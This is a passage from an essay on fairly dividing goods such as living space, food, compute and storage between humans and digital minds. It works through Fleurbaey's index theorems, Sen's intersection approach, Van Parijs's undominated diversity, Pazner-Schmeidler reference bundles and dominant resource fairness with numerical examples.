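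But these are reasons to correct or distrust preferences, and correcting them need not remove the contradiction. Harsanyi suggested using the preferences people would have if they were well informed and thinking clearly. The proof requires only that a human and a digital mind rank some bundles in opposite orders. They would still do so if both were perfectly informed, because the human would need food and the digital mind would have no use for it.

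Sprumont (2012), in *Resource egalitarianism with a dash of efficiency*, makes the opposite choice to Fleurbaey's. He keeps the requirement that society reduce dominance between people's bundles, and weakens the Pareto principle to a condition called Consensus. Under Consensus, one division is better than another if everybody thinks that every person's bundle, not just their own, is better in it. These two requirements are compatible. But Consensus does not rank the second division in the table above as better, although both parties prefer it, because the digital mind thinks (2, 11) is a better bundle than (10, 1) for anyone, including the human.

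Dominance is usually a sensible presumption among humans, because someone with more of everything probably has more of what they need. It is much less reliable between humans and digital minds, as the example of the near-starving human with 81 units of compute shows.

### Using only the bundles that minds hold

Arneson's dilemma is that an index of resources seems to require either imposing the same weights on everyone or measuring welfare. Fleurbaey shows in Theorems 3 and 4 that the dilemma holds, but only for an index that uses limited information.

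The theorems describe each mind by its bundle and a utility function, which assigns a number to every bundle it might have. The first table in this section gives some of these numbers. Fleurbaey considers three conditions:

- **Respect for preferences.** If a mind is indifferent between two bundles, it ranks equally high with either.
- **Independence of irrelevant utilities.** Only the utility a mind gets from the bundle it holds can affect its rank. Its utility from other bundles cannot.
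- **Ordinality.** Only the order of a mind's preferences counts. If we replace its utility numbers with others in the same order, its rank stays the same.

According to Theorem 3, an index that meets all three conditions must rank everyone who holds something as equally well off, whatever they hold. If we also require a mind to rank higher with a bundle it strictly prefers, no index meets all the conditions.

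Theorem 4 describes what is possible if we keep independence and give up one of the other two. With independence and ordinality, the index has to ignore preferences. Suppose the human and the digital mind both hold (2, 11), which has a utility of 19 for the human and 46 for the digital mind. Ordinality lets us add 27 to all the human's utilities, because this leaves their order unchanged. Both minds now get 46 from the same bundle. Independence means that their utilities from other bundles cannot affect their ranks, so the two must tie. The same argument works for any bundle, so the ranking can depend only on which bundle each mind holds.

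An index that satisfies independence and respect for preferences has to compare levels of welfare. The human gets 19 from (2, 11), and the digital mind gets 19 from (11, 2). A hypothetical third mind values space and compute equally and gets 19 from either bundle.

1. With (2, 11), the third mind ties with the human, because both get 19 from the same bundle.
2. The third mind is indifferent between (2, 11) and (11, 2), so it ranks equally high with either.
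3. With (11, 2), it ties with the digital mind, because both get 19 from that bundle.

So the human and the digital mind must tie because both have a utility of 19. If the index also ranks each mind higher whenever its utility is higher, it must rank all minds by their utility numbers. Someone must then decide that 19 on the human's scale is the same level of welfare as 19 on the digital mind's. Rawls wanted to avoid such comparisons, which Harsanyi's chooser needs.

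Fleurbaey's solution is to give up independence, because a mind's preferences about bundles it doesn't hold can be relevant. Suppose the total supply is 12 units of space and 12 of compute. The human holds (7, 1) and the digital mind holds (5, 11), so neither has more of both goods. An equal split would give each (6, 6). The human would prefer this to (7, 1), by 30 to 29, while the digital mind prefers what it has, by 49 to 30. If both have a right to an equal share, as the mathematician Hugo Steinhaus assumed in 1948, these preferences are a reason to think the human is treated worse. Independence would prevent the index from taking them into account, because nobody holds (6, 6).

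Greaves and Lederman recommend giving up Arrow's independence condition for rankings of whole lives. That condition corresponds to Fleurbaey's independence and ordinality conditions combined. Fleurbaey keeps ordinality, so his index needs only the order of each mind's preferences.

### What fixed weights overrule

A fixed weighting of living space, food, compute and storage meets the conditions of independence and ordinality, so by Theorem 4 it does not depend on preferences. Anyone who can count the goods can therefore calculate every mind's score. If all the weights are positive, the index also satisfies dominance.

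But in the four-goods illustration, each mind prefers its own bundle to the other's, so no fixed weighting can match both minds' preferences. A weighting that gives one mind's bundle a higher score contradicts the other mind's preference. A weighting that gives both bundles the same score matches neither preference, since neither mind is indifferent.

The errors can be large. With equal weights, the digital mind would gain 60 points by exchanging its bundle for the human's, but its life would shrink from 20 units to 5. If a unit of compute counts three times as much as a unit of anything else, the human would gain 60 points by taking the digital mind's bundle, which contains no food. Any positive weights will sometimes give a higher score to a bundle the human likes less, because enough extra storage can offset the points lost by removing all the food.

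Choosing the weights more carefully doesn't solve this. Tungodden and Vallentyne consider applying a single ranking of bundles to everyone, which could be a moral ideal or an average of existing preferences. One possible ideal values resources by how much they contribute to human dignity. A single ranking can compare any two minds' bundles, but it can't rank one bundle as better for the human and another as better for the digital mind.

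Every fixed weighting matches the preferences of some possible mind, one that would trade the goods at exactly those rates. In the two-goods example, a weight of 4 on space and 1 on compute matches the human's preferences, and would do so even if a digital mind had chosen it. But this doesn't make the weighting unjustified. Fleurbaey calls any index that ignores preferences "perfectionist". Philosophers often use that word for the view that some ways of living are better than others, but he says he means only that the index does not depend on what individuals prefer. A government could therefore use fixed weights without believing that human lives are better than digital ones.

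It might have other reasons for doing so. During a power shortage, officials may need a rule they can apply within an hour, without studying anyone's preferences. They may suspect that a company has designed its digital minds to demand too much. Or representatives of both kinds of mind may have agreed on the weights in advance, knowing that the index would sometimes misjudge their interests. Each of these reasons could justify a weighting to a mind whose preferences it overrules, but nobody could defend the weighting by claiming that it favours no one's preferences.

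## Ranking only the cases on which all minds agree

Fixed weights rank every pair of bundles, including pairs that the minds themselves would rank in the opposite order. A more cautious method ranks two bundles only when every acceptable set of weights puts them in the same order. It leaves other pairs unranked, so the result is a partial ordering.

In *The Standard of Living*, Amartya Sen (1985) treated comparing two people as straightforward when one has more of everything. His more cautious method, the "intersection approach", also covers some cases in which each has more of something. In a later book, which Tungodden and Vallentyne quote, he wrote that this can take us "quite a distance". He had used a similar idea for well-being. Even someone unsure how to compare different people's well-being can tell that Nero did not gain more from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost.

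The method would suit the OECD's Better Life Index, published in 2011, which lets users choose the weights. One country would rank above another only if it scored higher under every user's weights.

### What each new kind of mind removes

Take bundles of living space and compute again, and let the two weights add up to 1. Suppose humans disagree about how much living space matters, but all give it a weight between 0.5 and 0.8. Compare (10, 2), which has 10 units of living space and 2 of compute, with (6, 4):

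| Weight on living space | Score of (10, 2) | Score of (6, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8.4 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.4 |

Every human weighting favours (10, 2). Any weight on living space above one third does, so humans could disagree a good deal more without changing the result. But a digital mind that gives living space a weight of 0.2 prefers (6, 4). Once we include its weights, the two bundles are unranked, even if both belong to humans and every human agrees about which is better.

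Two unranked bundles are not necessarily equal. If (10, 2) and (6, 4) were equal, adding a unit of living space to (10, 2) would put it ahead. But (11, 2) scores only 3.8 with the digital mind's weights, still below (6, 4), so the two remain unranked.

To see how much the method loses as we admit more kinds of mind, keep (6, 4) fixed and ask how much living space a bundle with 2 units of compute needs in order to beat it:

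| Weights on living space | Always loses to (6, 4) | Unranked | Always beats (6, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.8 | below 6.5 units | 6.5 to 8 | above 8 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | below 6.5 | 6.5 to 14 | above 14 |
| 0.1 to 0.8 | below 6.5 | 6.5 to 24 | above 24 |
| 0 to 0.8 | below 6.5 | 6.5 or more | never |
| 0 to 1 | below 6 | 6 or more | never |

The last row includes one mind that cares only about compute and another that cares only about living space. This reduces the shared ranking to dominance, so (6, 4) ranks above another bundle only when it has more of both goods.

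Only the highest and lowest weights affect this ranking. Adding a million minds with weights between 0.2 and 0.8, or a million copies of the digital mind, would not change it. That is an advantage over averaging the weights, because the average moves towards whichever kind of mind is more numerous. But it also means that a single mind with extreme preferences removes as many comparisons as a billion such minds would.

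Food is the biggest obstacle to agreement in the four-goods illustration. The digital mind gives it no weight, so no amount of extra food can make up for losing even a little compute.

### Whose weights to use in each comparison

It seems odd that a digital mind's preferences affect a comparison between two humans. A natural fix is to use only the weights of the minds we are comparing. We would then compare two humans by human weights, and judge a change in one mind's bundle by that mind's weights. For a human and a digital mind, we would require both to agree on the ranking.

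This repair brings back the circle from the previous section. A human and a digital mind would agree that more of both goods is better, so dominance would still hold between them, and each would still rank its own bundles by its own preferences.

Using one range of weights for everybody avoids the circularity, but the index then often doesn't show when someone is better off. The human in the earlier example would gladly swap (2, 11) for (10, 1), but the index would leave the two bundles unranked because the digital mind would refuse the same swap. Brun and Tungodden proved that the method can also conflict with the Pareto principle.

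Tungodden and Vallentyne think the intersection approach ranks too many pairs. If everyone wants more of every good, all the weights are positive, so anyone with more of every good must rank higher. The approach therefore implies dominance between different minds, a principle they reject.

They suggest a partial ordering that doesn't need it. Two minds tie if they have the same preferences and the same bundle, or if their preferences are mirror images and their bundles are too. The human with (10, 1) ties with the digital mind with (1, 10), since each has 10 units of the good it cares about more and 1 unit of the other. The human prefers (10, 1) to (2, 11), so the digital mind with (1, 10) ranks above a human with (2, 11), even though that human has more of both goods.

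This ordering treats the two minds evenly and needs no common scale of welfare. But it applies only when one mind's preferences match the other's after we swap the roles of the goods and, if necessary, change the units. In the four-goods illustration, the human needs all four goods and the digital mind needs three, so no swap can make their preferences match, and the ordering never ranks those two. Tungodden and Vallentyne concede that it may cover few pairs of people, and say that nobody has yet found a plausible way to extend it.

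### A difference principle without an index

Gibbard replaced Rawls's index with a partial ordering of "prospects for opportunities", meaning roughly what people can expect to have the chance to do or get. He thought that a difference principle based on this ordering fitted much of what Rawls had written.

But a partial ordering may have no single worst-off position. Suppose one human has (10, 4), another has (6, 2) and a digital mind has (1, 10), and we accept weights on living space from 0.2 to 0.8. The first human ranks above the second, but the digital mind is unranked against both. Nobody ranks below the second human or the digital mind, so each has some claim to be the worst off.

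A reform that helps both the digital mind and the second human is an improvement by this standard. But if a reform takes compute from the digital mind to house the second human, the ordering does not determine which of them should have priority. Such conflicts might arise only occasionally among humans with similar needs, but they would be the usual case where humans and digital minds compete for land and electricity.

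### Undominated diversity

The philosopher Bruce Ackerman proposed a unanimity test for genetic inequality. Some people are born stronger and others more musical, and there is no agreed way to add up such gifts. Under his idea of undominated genetic diversity, someone's genetic endowment is unjustly poor only if there is another person whose endowment everybody would prefer.

Van Parijs (1990), in *Equal Endowments as Undominated Diversity*, extended the idea from genes to talents and resources in general. He wanted a form of equality suited to people who differ in both tastes and talents, and described his proposal as potential freedom from envy. A division is envy-free if nobody prefers another's bundle to their own. Under undominated diversity, someone who envies another person's bundle has no claim as long as somebody in the society prefers the envious person's bundle to the envied one.

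*Equity Criteria Based on the Dominance Principle and Individual Preferences* (Sakamoto 2018) gives a formal version for bundles of goods. For any two individuals *i* and *j*, there must be some individual *k* who finds *i*'s bundle at least as good as *j*'s. If *k* always had to be *i*, the condition would be envy-freeness.

The obvious objection is that one person's unusual taste can defeat a claim. If a single person in a country regarded blindness as a blessing, blind people there would be owed nothing. Van Parijs replies in *Real Freedom for All* (1995) by restricting which preferences count. People must understand what each endowment would involve, and their outlook must be genuinely available to others in the society. This excludes anyone who favors blindness without understanding what it is like, and members of isolated groups whose outlook others could not adopt.

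### A hungry human with spare storage

Suppose two humans each have 80 units of living space, 20 of compute and 20 of storage. One has 80 units of food and the other has 4. Given the needs in the four-goods illustration, the first gets 20 units of life and the second gets 1. All the humans would prefer the first bundle.

The digital mind, though, would get 5 units of life from either bundle, because compute would run out first. It therefore finds the hungry human's bundle as good as the other, which is enough to satisfy Sakamoto's formal condition, so the hungry human has no claim. This problem does not arise in Sakamoto's own model, which assumes that everyone wants more of every good.

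We could fix this by letting a claim succeed when some minds prefer the other bundle and the rest are indifferent. But the claim would fail again if the hungry human had 40 more units of storage and there were another digital mind that kept a large archive. Each unit of that mind's life takes 1 unit of living space, 1 of compute and 4 of storage. It would prefer the hungry human's bundle, which would give it 15 units of life, to the well-fed human's, which would give it only 5.

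The intersection approach doesn't help either. If we weight goods by need, the human's weights put the well-fed human ahead by 680 to 416, while the archive's put the hungry human ahead by 340 to 180, so the approach leaves the two humans unranked. This would matter less if the hungry human could sell the storage for food, but neither method considers whether anyone is willing to buy it.

Van Parijs's restriction partly rescues the hungry human's claim. The archive meets the first requirement because it understands what storage is for. It fails the second because a human cannot adopt an outlook on which storage matters and food does not. We can therefore ignore the archive when judging that claim.

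If a digital mind cannot adopt a human outlook, the same reasoning excludes human preferences when it makes a claim. Each kind of mind would then judge only claims against its own kind. That seems right when a hungry human has a claim against a well-fed human neighbor. But it does not settle a hungry human's claim against a digital mind, because hardly any outlook would be available to both.

The restriction may make it harder for digital minds than for humans to establish a claim. If engineers can rewrite a digital mind's preferences, a great many outlooks are in some sense available to it, including some in which its present bundle looks excellent. The more outlooks there are, the more likely it is that the claim fails on at least one of them. A company could also defeat a claim by building a mind that likes whatever the claimant has.

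### Consensus among all minds

In a discussion paper from Hitotsubashi University in Tokyo, Sakamoto looks for rankings that at least never contradict a unanimous view. He objects that methods like the Human Development Index can contradict one. In his example, one bundle has 4 units of spending on food, 1 of spending on education and a health level of 0.8, and another has 2.5, 2 and 1. An index with equal weights ranks the first bundle higher, by 5.8 to 5.5, even if everyone prefers the second because they care much more about education and health than about food.

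The example adds its components, whereas the Human Development Index now multiplies them. Multiplying puts the second bundle ahead, by 5 to 3.2, but this only changes which tastes the index conflicts with. If everybody valued the three items equally, they would all prefer the first bundle, even though the index would rank it lower.

Sakamoto imposes two conditions on comparisons between individuals:

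- **Dominance.** Someone with at least as much of every good ranks at least as high, and someone with more of some good and no less of any other ranks higher.
- **Monotonicity.** If everybody finds one bundle at least as good as another, then anyone who holds the first ranks at least as high as anyone who holds the second.

Together they imply a consensus condition like Sprumont's: if everybody strictly prefers one bundle to another, whoever holds the preferred bundle ranks strictly higher. Suppose everybody strictly prefers bundle A to bundle B. We can remove a little of every good from A and still leave a bundle that everybody prefers to B. By monotonicity, the holder of A would rank at least as high as the holder of B even with this smaller bundle. By dominance, the holder of A ranks strictly higher with A than with the smaller bundle, and therefore strictly above the holder of B.

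Ranking only the cases on which all minds agree is a weak form of respect for preferences. Dominance requires the index to rank two minds with the same bundle equally, so a bundle's rank cannot depend on which mind holds it. Everyone's preferences help to rank the bundles, but a mind's preferences get no extra weight in ranking its own bundle. If the index must also compare any two bundles using only the minds' preferences between those two, Arrow's theorem applies, and the ranking has to follow a single individual's preferences.

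Sakamoto gives up that last requirement and proposes several complete rankings. One of them, the "minimum consensus", finds for each mind the bundle with the same number of units of every good that the mind considers as good as the given bundle. The lowest of these numbers across all minds is the given bundle's score. (The method allows other proportions too.) For minds that trade living space and compute at constant rates, these numbers are the scores in the first table of this section. With humans alone, the lowest numbers are 6 for (10, 2) and 5 for (6, 4), so (10, 2) ranks higher. Adding the digital mind lowers them to 3.6 and 4.4, so (6, 4) ranks higher.

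Under the minimum consensus, one digital mind reverses a comparison on which all humans agree. The intersection approach would leave the two bundles unranked rather than reverse their order. Another of Sakamoto's rankings adds up the answers instead of taking the lowest. Under that ranking, with one human at each end of the human range, (10, 2) would stay ahead until five copies of the digital mind had joined.

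Sakamoto recognises that a few bizarre preferences could distort such rankings, and suggests a median rule. The rule orders people by how much money each would need, at given prices, to be as well off as with a chosen bundle. It then ranks all bundles by the preferences of the person in the middle, so a few eccentrics at either end make little difference. But if identical copies of one digital mind made up more than half the population, the one in the middle would be a copy, and its preferences would determine how well off every human was judged to be.

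Rules other than the median rule also choose one individual's preferences in this way. Sakamoto extends the comparison from individuals to whole divisions of goods, and requires the ranking to be continuous and to ignore anyone whose situation doesn't change. If the ranking also satisfies dominance and favours any change that everyone strictly prefers, it must value bundles exactly as one of the individuals does. That individual may differ between populations, but someone still has to decide how to choose them.

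### A threshold for each kind of mind

A starving human seems clearly worse off than a flourishing digital mind, whatever resources a digital archive would prefer. We could preserve this judgement by setting a threshold for each kind of mind and ranking anyone below their threshold under anyone above theirs. If both thresholds were 10 units of life, a starving human with 1 unit would rank below a digital mind with 20.

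This method is consistent if each threshold follows the mind's own preferences, as these do. Each mind ranks its own bundles, and only the thresholds allow comparisons between minds. The method avoids the circle because it gives up dominance. A human with plenty of compute and almost no food can rank below a digital mind that has less of everything. The method also leaves many pairs unranked, including any human and digital mind who are both above their thresholds.

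It is less clear what should set the thresholds. Valletta's *A Fair Solution to the Compensation Problem* (2007) studied how to share a sum of money among people with different talents or disabilities. One of its examples, Italy's disability scheme, paid nothing to people whose assessed disability was below 33%. Valletta found that it can be best to compensate only people below a certain level of talent, which depends on how scarce the money is and how much priority the planner gives to the worst off. He found no justification for the scheme's sudden jumps in benefits, which treat people alike even when their disabilities differ considerably.

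In Valletta's model everyone agrees that more talent is better, so one threshold can apply to everybody. A human and a digital mind share no such scale. Setting both thresholds at 10 units of life assumes that 10 units are as urgent for one as for the other, which is the same kind of judgement that Harsanyi's chooser needed.

Scarcity is not a fair basis for setting the thresholds either. In the original illustration, the supply allows the human and the digital mind 20 units of life each, which is just enough for thresholds of 20. If the digital mind were copied once and the human kept 20 units, the two digital minds could have only 10 each. Someone would have to lower a threshold, and whoever made the copy would have caused the shortage.

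Survival may be a less objective standard than it looks. A human dies without enough food, but a digital mind may have no comparable minimum, since its operators could run it slowly, or save it and restart it years later. If being paused counts as a kind of death, the mind's threshold is high, and if it is more like sleep, the threshold could be close to zero. Measuring the mind's power consumption would not settle which is right.

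## Measuring each mind against a reference bundle

To set a threshold for each kind of mind, someone has to decide how many units of human life are as urgent as a given number of units of a digital mind's life. In 1978 the economists Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler proposed a method that avoids this decision. It counts a division as equal if there is a single bundle that everybody finds exactly as good as their own. Everyone is then as well off, by their own standards, as if they all held that bundle.

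To turn the test into an index, we choose a mix of goods, called the reference bundle. A mind's score is the multiple of the reference bundle that it considers as good as its own bundle. A mind that is indifferent between its own bundle and half the reference bundle scores 0.5.

In the earlier example with two goods, the human ranks bundles by 4 × space + compute and the digital mind by space + 4 × compute. If the reference bundle is one unit of each good, the human's number for it is 5. The human's number for (10, 1) is 41, so a human with that bundle scores 41/5 = 8.2. The digital mind with (1, 10) also scores 8.2. Doubling all the human's numbers would double both the 41 and the 5, so the score would stay the same. The index therefore depends only on the order in which each mind ranks bundles and does not require comparing levels of welfare.

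### What the method gives up

A human with (2, 11) scores 19/5 = 3.8 and ranks below the digital mind with (1, 10) despite having more of both goods, so the method violates dominance. Dominance still holds among multiples of the reference bundle, so anyone with (3, 3) ranks above anyone with (2, 2).

The method also gives up independence, because a mind's score depends on what it thinks of bundles that nobody holds. Fleurbaey accepts this because fairness can depend on such opinions, as when someone would rather have had an equal share of everything. He also proves that no continuous index can respect preferences, satisfy independence and apply dominance even to a thin set of bundles, provided that every mind finds each bundle it might hold exactly as good as some bundle in the set.

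Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2012) show in *Behavioral Fair Social Choice* that an index of this kind has to work much as Pazner and Schmeidler's does. Suppose we choose a set of bundles and replace each mind's bundle with the one in the set that the mind finds equally good. Nobody's rank changes, and dominance then ranks the replacements the same way for everyone. The method works only if the set forms a path along which no good ever decreases in amount. The simplest such path consists of the multiples of a reference bundle.

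Some critics object to judging a real division by an imaginary one, because there may not be enough goods to give everyone the matching bundle. *Fair Allocation Rules*, a survey of the economics of fair division, replies that theories of bargaining and apportionment also make such comparisons. It is harder to decide which imaginary division to use.

### How the reference decides the ranking

In the original four-goods division, the human and the digital mind each get 20 units of life. Their scores depend on the reference bundle:

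| Reference bundle (space, food, compute, storage) | Human | Digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| (100, 100, 100, 100) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (100, 100, 25, 25) | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| (25, 25, 100, 50) | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| (100, 10, 100, 100) | 8 | 0.8 |
| (100, 0, 100, 100) | no finite score | 0.8 |

The bundle in the second row contains exactly the resources needed for 25 units of human life. The human has 20 units, so the score is 20/25 = 0.8. The same bundle would give the digital mind only 6.25 units, because compute would run out, so its score is 20/6.25 = 3.2. The bundle in the third row contains the resources needed for 25 units of the digital mind's life, plus 25 units of food, and the scores swap. The bundle in the last row has no food, so no multiple of it would keep a human alive, and the human has no finite score.

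A mind whose needs match the reference bundle gets the most out of it, so a small multiple of that bundle is as good for the mind as what it already has. This gives the mind a low score and makes it look poor. Weighted sums had the opposite bias, since the human's own weights made the human look rich. If help goes to whoever has the lowest score, humans would want a reference bundle full of land and food.

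Only the proportions of the reference bundle matter, because doubling every amount in it halves every score. In this example, the digital mind's score can't be more than four times the human's with any reference. But the human's score can exceed the digital mind's by any factor, because removing food from the reference raises the human's score without changing the digital mind's. Someone who wanted to show that humans were well supplied could choose a reference with very little food.

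Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, call the choice of reference normative and say that an ethical theory should ideally guide it. One option they describe is a bundle that contains the poverty threshold for each good. If we drew the thresholds from human needs, say at (40, 40, 10, 10), the human would be at twice the poverty level and the digital mind at eight times. We could give each kind of mind its own thresholds, but then we would have to decide when a digital mind is as poor as a poor human.

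### Equivalent income

Welfare economists often use a form of this method called equivalent income. A person's equivalent income is the income that would leave them as well off as they are now if everything else in their situation were at a reference level. If *y* is their actual income and *b* describes the rest of their situation, their equivalent income is the *y*\* that makes them indifferent between (*y*, *b*) and (*y*\*, *b*\*), where *b*\* is the reference level.

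Suppose Ann earns $40,000, has a bad back, and would give up $12,000 a year to be healthy. With perfect health as the reference, her equivalent income is $28,000. Ben, who is healthy and earns $30,000, is better off than Ann by this measure, although he earns less.

Fleurbaey and Schokkaert argue for choosing perfect health as the reference. If two people are equally unwell, the richer one may fairly claim to be worse off because health matters more to him. He has no such claim if both are perfectly healthy, so we can then compare their incomes and ignore their tastes.

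A good that can serve as income for both a human and a digital mind is harder to find. Suppose that, with 100 units of every good except compute, the human would need 20 units of compute to be as well off as now and the digital mind would need 80. The digital mind then has four times the human's "equivalent compute". But if we vary living space instead, the human might need 80 units and the digital mind 20, and by that measure the human is four times as well off.

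Money can buy any of these goods, but measuring with it requires a set of reference prices. A money-metric index assigns each mind the smallest sum that would keep it as well off as it is now at those prices. By this index, the human is better off than the digital mind at the prices of the mostly human economy, but worse off at those of the mostly digital one.

Adler and Decancq describe another objection to money metrics, which Blackorby and Donaldson raised in 1988. A policy that gives extra weight to people with low scores, but not absolute priority, can reject some transfers of goods from rich to poor. Blackorby and Donaldson thought this discredited money metrics. Bosmans and colleagues replied in 2018 that some of these transfers are bad, because they take goods from someone who values them greatly and give them to someone who doesn't. Taking food from a rich human to give to a poor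 digital mind would be an extreme case.

All these indexes require each mind to judge situations it may never have been in. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert doubt that someone disabled since birth can always say how much they would give up for slightly better health if they were already nearly healthy. They therefore allow incomplete preferences and calculate the lowest and highest equivalent incomes that fit what we know of a person's preferences. One person is clearly better off than another if their lowest figure is above the other's highest. When the ranges overlap, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert suggest comparing the lowest figures, a "safety principle" that makes us less likely to overlook someone who is very badly off.

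If we knew only that a digital mind's score was between 0.5 and 1.1, the safety principle would rank it below a human who scored exactly 0.8. That seems right for a mind nobody understands well yet. But it would also give a company a reason to keep its digital minds' preferences vague.

### Dominant resource fairness

Computer scientists arrived at a similar method for sharing computing clusters. In 2011, Ghodsi and colleagues proposed dominant resource fairness in place of asset fairness. A claimant's dominant share is the largest fraction it takes of the total supply of any one good. The rule gives everyone the same dominant share and makes that share as large as the supply allows.

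*Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness* (Parkes, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) points out that this is Pazner and Schmeidler's idea applied to claimants who need resources in fixed proportions, with the total supply as the reference bundle. A mind that uses 80% of the compute and a smaller share of everything else would need 80% of the total supply to do as well, so its score is its dominant share.

They also give a formula for the common share. For each claimant *i* and good *r*, work out what fraction of the supply of *r* one task (or one unit of life) takes. Then divide all of claimant *i*'s fractions by the largest of them, and call the results *d*ᵢᵣ. If everyone needs some of every good, each claimant's dominant share is

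*x* = 1 / maxᵣ Σᵢ *d*ᵢᵣ

In other words, we add up the *d*s for each good and divide 1 by the largest total.

Ghodsi and colleagues' standard example is a cluster with 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of the first user's tasks takes 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, or 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory. Dividing both fractions by the larger one gives ½ and 1. Each of the second user's tasks takes 3 processors and 1 gigabyte, or 1/3 and 1/18 of the supply, and the same division gives 1 and 1/6. The totals are 1½ for processors and 1⅙ for memory. Processors run out first, so *x*, the fraction each user gets of the resource it needs most, is 1 ÷ 1½, or ⅔. The first user gets 3 processors and 12 gigabytes, enough for 3 tasks, and the second gets 6 processors and 2 gigabytes, enough for 2.

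Here is the same calculation for the human and the digital mind:

| | Living space | Food | Compute | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Digital mind | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The largest total is 1.25, so *x* is 0.8. Multiplying each party's row by 80 gives the human (80, 80, 20, 20) and the digital mind (20, 0, 80, 40), the division used throughout this example. The case for this division no longer rests only on matching numbers of life units, because changing the length of either unit would not change the result.

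Engineers have built the rule into Apache Mesos and Hadoop YARN, two systems that manage large clusters, according to *Tight Worst-Case Completion-Time Bounds for Dominant Resource Fairness* (Blue, Im and Lindermayr, 2026).

### Four properties and their proofs

Ghodsi and colleagues proved that dominant resource fairness has four properties. The arguments are short when everyone needs some of every good:

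- **Everyone does at least as well as with an equal split.** None of the *d*s is above 1, so with *n* claimants no total is above *n*, and *x* is at least 1/*n*.
- **Nobody envies anyone.** Nobody holds more than a fraction *x* of any good, so no other bundle contains more of a claimant's dominant good than its own does.
- **No change could help one claimant without hurting another.** This is Pareto efficiency. It holds because at least one good that everyone needs has run out.
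- **Nobody gains by lying about their needs.** If a lie lowers *x* or leaves it the same, the liar gets no more of their dominant good. If it raises *x*, everyone else gets more of the good that had run out, so less remains for the liar.

The protection against lying would be useful if companies made reports on behalf of their digital minds, but it covers only false reports. It wouldn't apply to a company that actually redesigned a mind to need different goods, because the company's report would be true.

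### Minds that need none of a good

The proofs above do not quite cover this case, because the digital mind needs no food. Parkes and colleagues extend the rule by dividing the goods in rounds. The first round stops when a good runs out. Anyone who needs that good drops out, and the others continue to share what remains. They prove that the four properties still hold, and that no group can benefit all its members by lying. The original example has no second round, because both parties need the living space and compute that have run out.

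After several rounds, dominant shares can be unequal, and needing a tiny amount of a resource can greatly change a user's allocation. In one of Parkes and colleagues' examples, a user gets all of the first resource if they need none of the second, but about half of the first if they need a trace of the second.

This could matter a great deal to humans if digital minds are easy to copy. Suppose ten digital minds share the same supplies with one human. The total for compute is then 10.25, so everyone's dominant share is just under 10%. The human gets 2.4 units of life before the compute runs out, which leaves 90 units of food and 66 of living space unused. If the human needed no compute, a second round would raise the human's total to 18.75 units of life. But a human who needed a hundredth of a unit of compute for each unit of life would get only 2.5.

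The division with ten digital minds is Pareto efficient but hard to defend. If the human had 10 units of compute instead of 2.4, human life would rise from 2.4 units to 10, and each digital mind's would fall only from 2.44 to 2.25. More generally, Parkes and colleagues show that if each user's welfare is measured by its dominant share, the rule can reduce total welfare to about 1/*m* of the best possible, where *m* is the number of resources. They also prove that any rule that guarantees each user at least the value of an equal split, prevents envy or discourages lying can do just as badly.

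Blue and colleagues find that dominant resource fairness can also delay jobs. Suppose 100 jobs each need a different one of 100 resources, and 10 more jobs need all 100. Each job would take one hour if run alone. Dominant resource fairness runs all 110 jobs at one eleventh of full speed, so each finishes after 11 hours, for a total completion time of 1,210 hours. Running the 100 simple jobs first and the others one at a time reduces the total to 165 hours. Blue and colleagues prove that, at worst, the ratio between the two totals grows with the square root of the number of resources. A rival rule called proportional fairness avoids that growth, but users can sometimes gain under it by lying about their needs.

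### When needs are not in fixed proportions

Without fixed proportions, equal scores no longer rule out envy. Suppose two humans and two digital minds share 100 units of living space and 100 of compute, and all of them trade the goods at constant rates. One human would give up 4 units of compute for a unit of space, and the other would give up only 2. Each digital mind would give up 4 units of space for a unit of compute. The efficient division with equal scores is:

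| | Living space | Compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human | 46.9 | 0 | 37.5 |
| Second human | 53.1 | 6.3 | 37.5 |
| Each digital mind | 0 | 46.9 | 37.5 |

The second human has more of both goods than the first, and the first would rather have the second's bundle. They score the same because the first human cares less about the compute in the reference bundle and so needs less space to make up for it. *Fair Allocation Rules* reports that in some cases with three or more parties, every efficient division that passes Pazner and Schmeidler's test gives one party more of every good than another.

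Few real needs have exactly fixed proportions. *Dependency-Aware Dominant Resource Fairness for Multi-Tenant Multi-Resource Systems* (Braik, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) studies mobile networks, where the need for computing does not rise in a fixed ratio to the need for radio capacity. In these networks, a rule based on a fixed ratio hands out resources that nobody can use.

Braik and colleagues also object that a claimant's dominant resource may not be scarce. In their example there are 10 units each of two resources. One user wants 6 units of the first and 9 of the second, and another wants 8 and 1. Only the first resource is short, but dominant resource fairness gives the first user 4 units of it and the second user 6, because the first user takes so much of the second resource. Braik and colleagues would give each user 5 units of the first resource.

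The same thing could happen to a human who eats a lot. If a unit of human life took 5 units of food instead of 4, food would become the human's dominant good. The human's life would fall from 20 units to 16.7, even though 17 units of food that the digital mind doesn't want would be left over.

Braik and colleagues' version equalises shares only of scarce goods and gives claimants with small demands all they ask for. They tested it on records from Amazon's cloud service and on a model of a mobile network. It raised users' effective satisfaction by up to 80% and cut waste by up to 60% compared with methods that ignore how resources depend on one another. This version would help the human who eats a lot, but someone would have to keep track of which goods were scarce.

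### Doubling the compute

If total supply is the reference, a change in supply can change a mind's score even when its holdings stay the same. This makes the reference less neutral than it seems, even though nobody has to invent the bundle. Suppose the supply of compute doubles to 200 while everything else stays the same. The digital mind's 80 units of compute are now 40% of the compute supply, and its 40 units of storage are still 40% of the storage supply. Its score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 although it has lost nothing, while the human still scores 0.8.

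To equalise the scores again, the rule has to give the digital mind more. Compute and storage are plentiful, but the digital mind also needs living space, and all of that is in use. The human therefore gives up 13.3 units of living space. Both scores are then 0.67. The human falls from 20 units of life to 16.7, and the digital mind rises from 20 to 33.3.

| | Human's life | Digital mind's life |
|---|---|---|
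| Before the increase | 20 | 20 |
| After, with the new supply as reference | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| After, with the old supply as reference | 20 | 20 |
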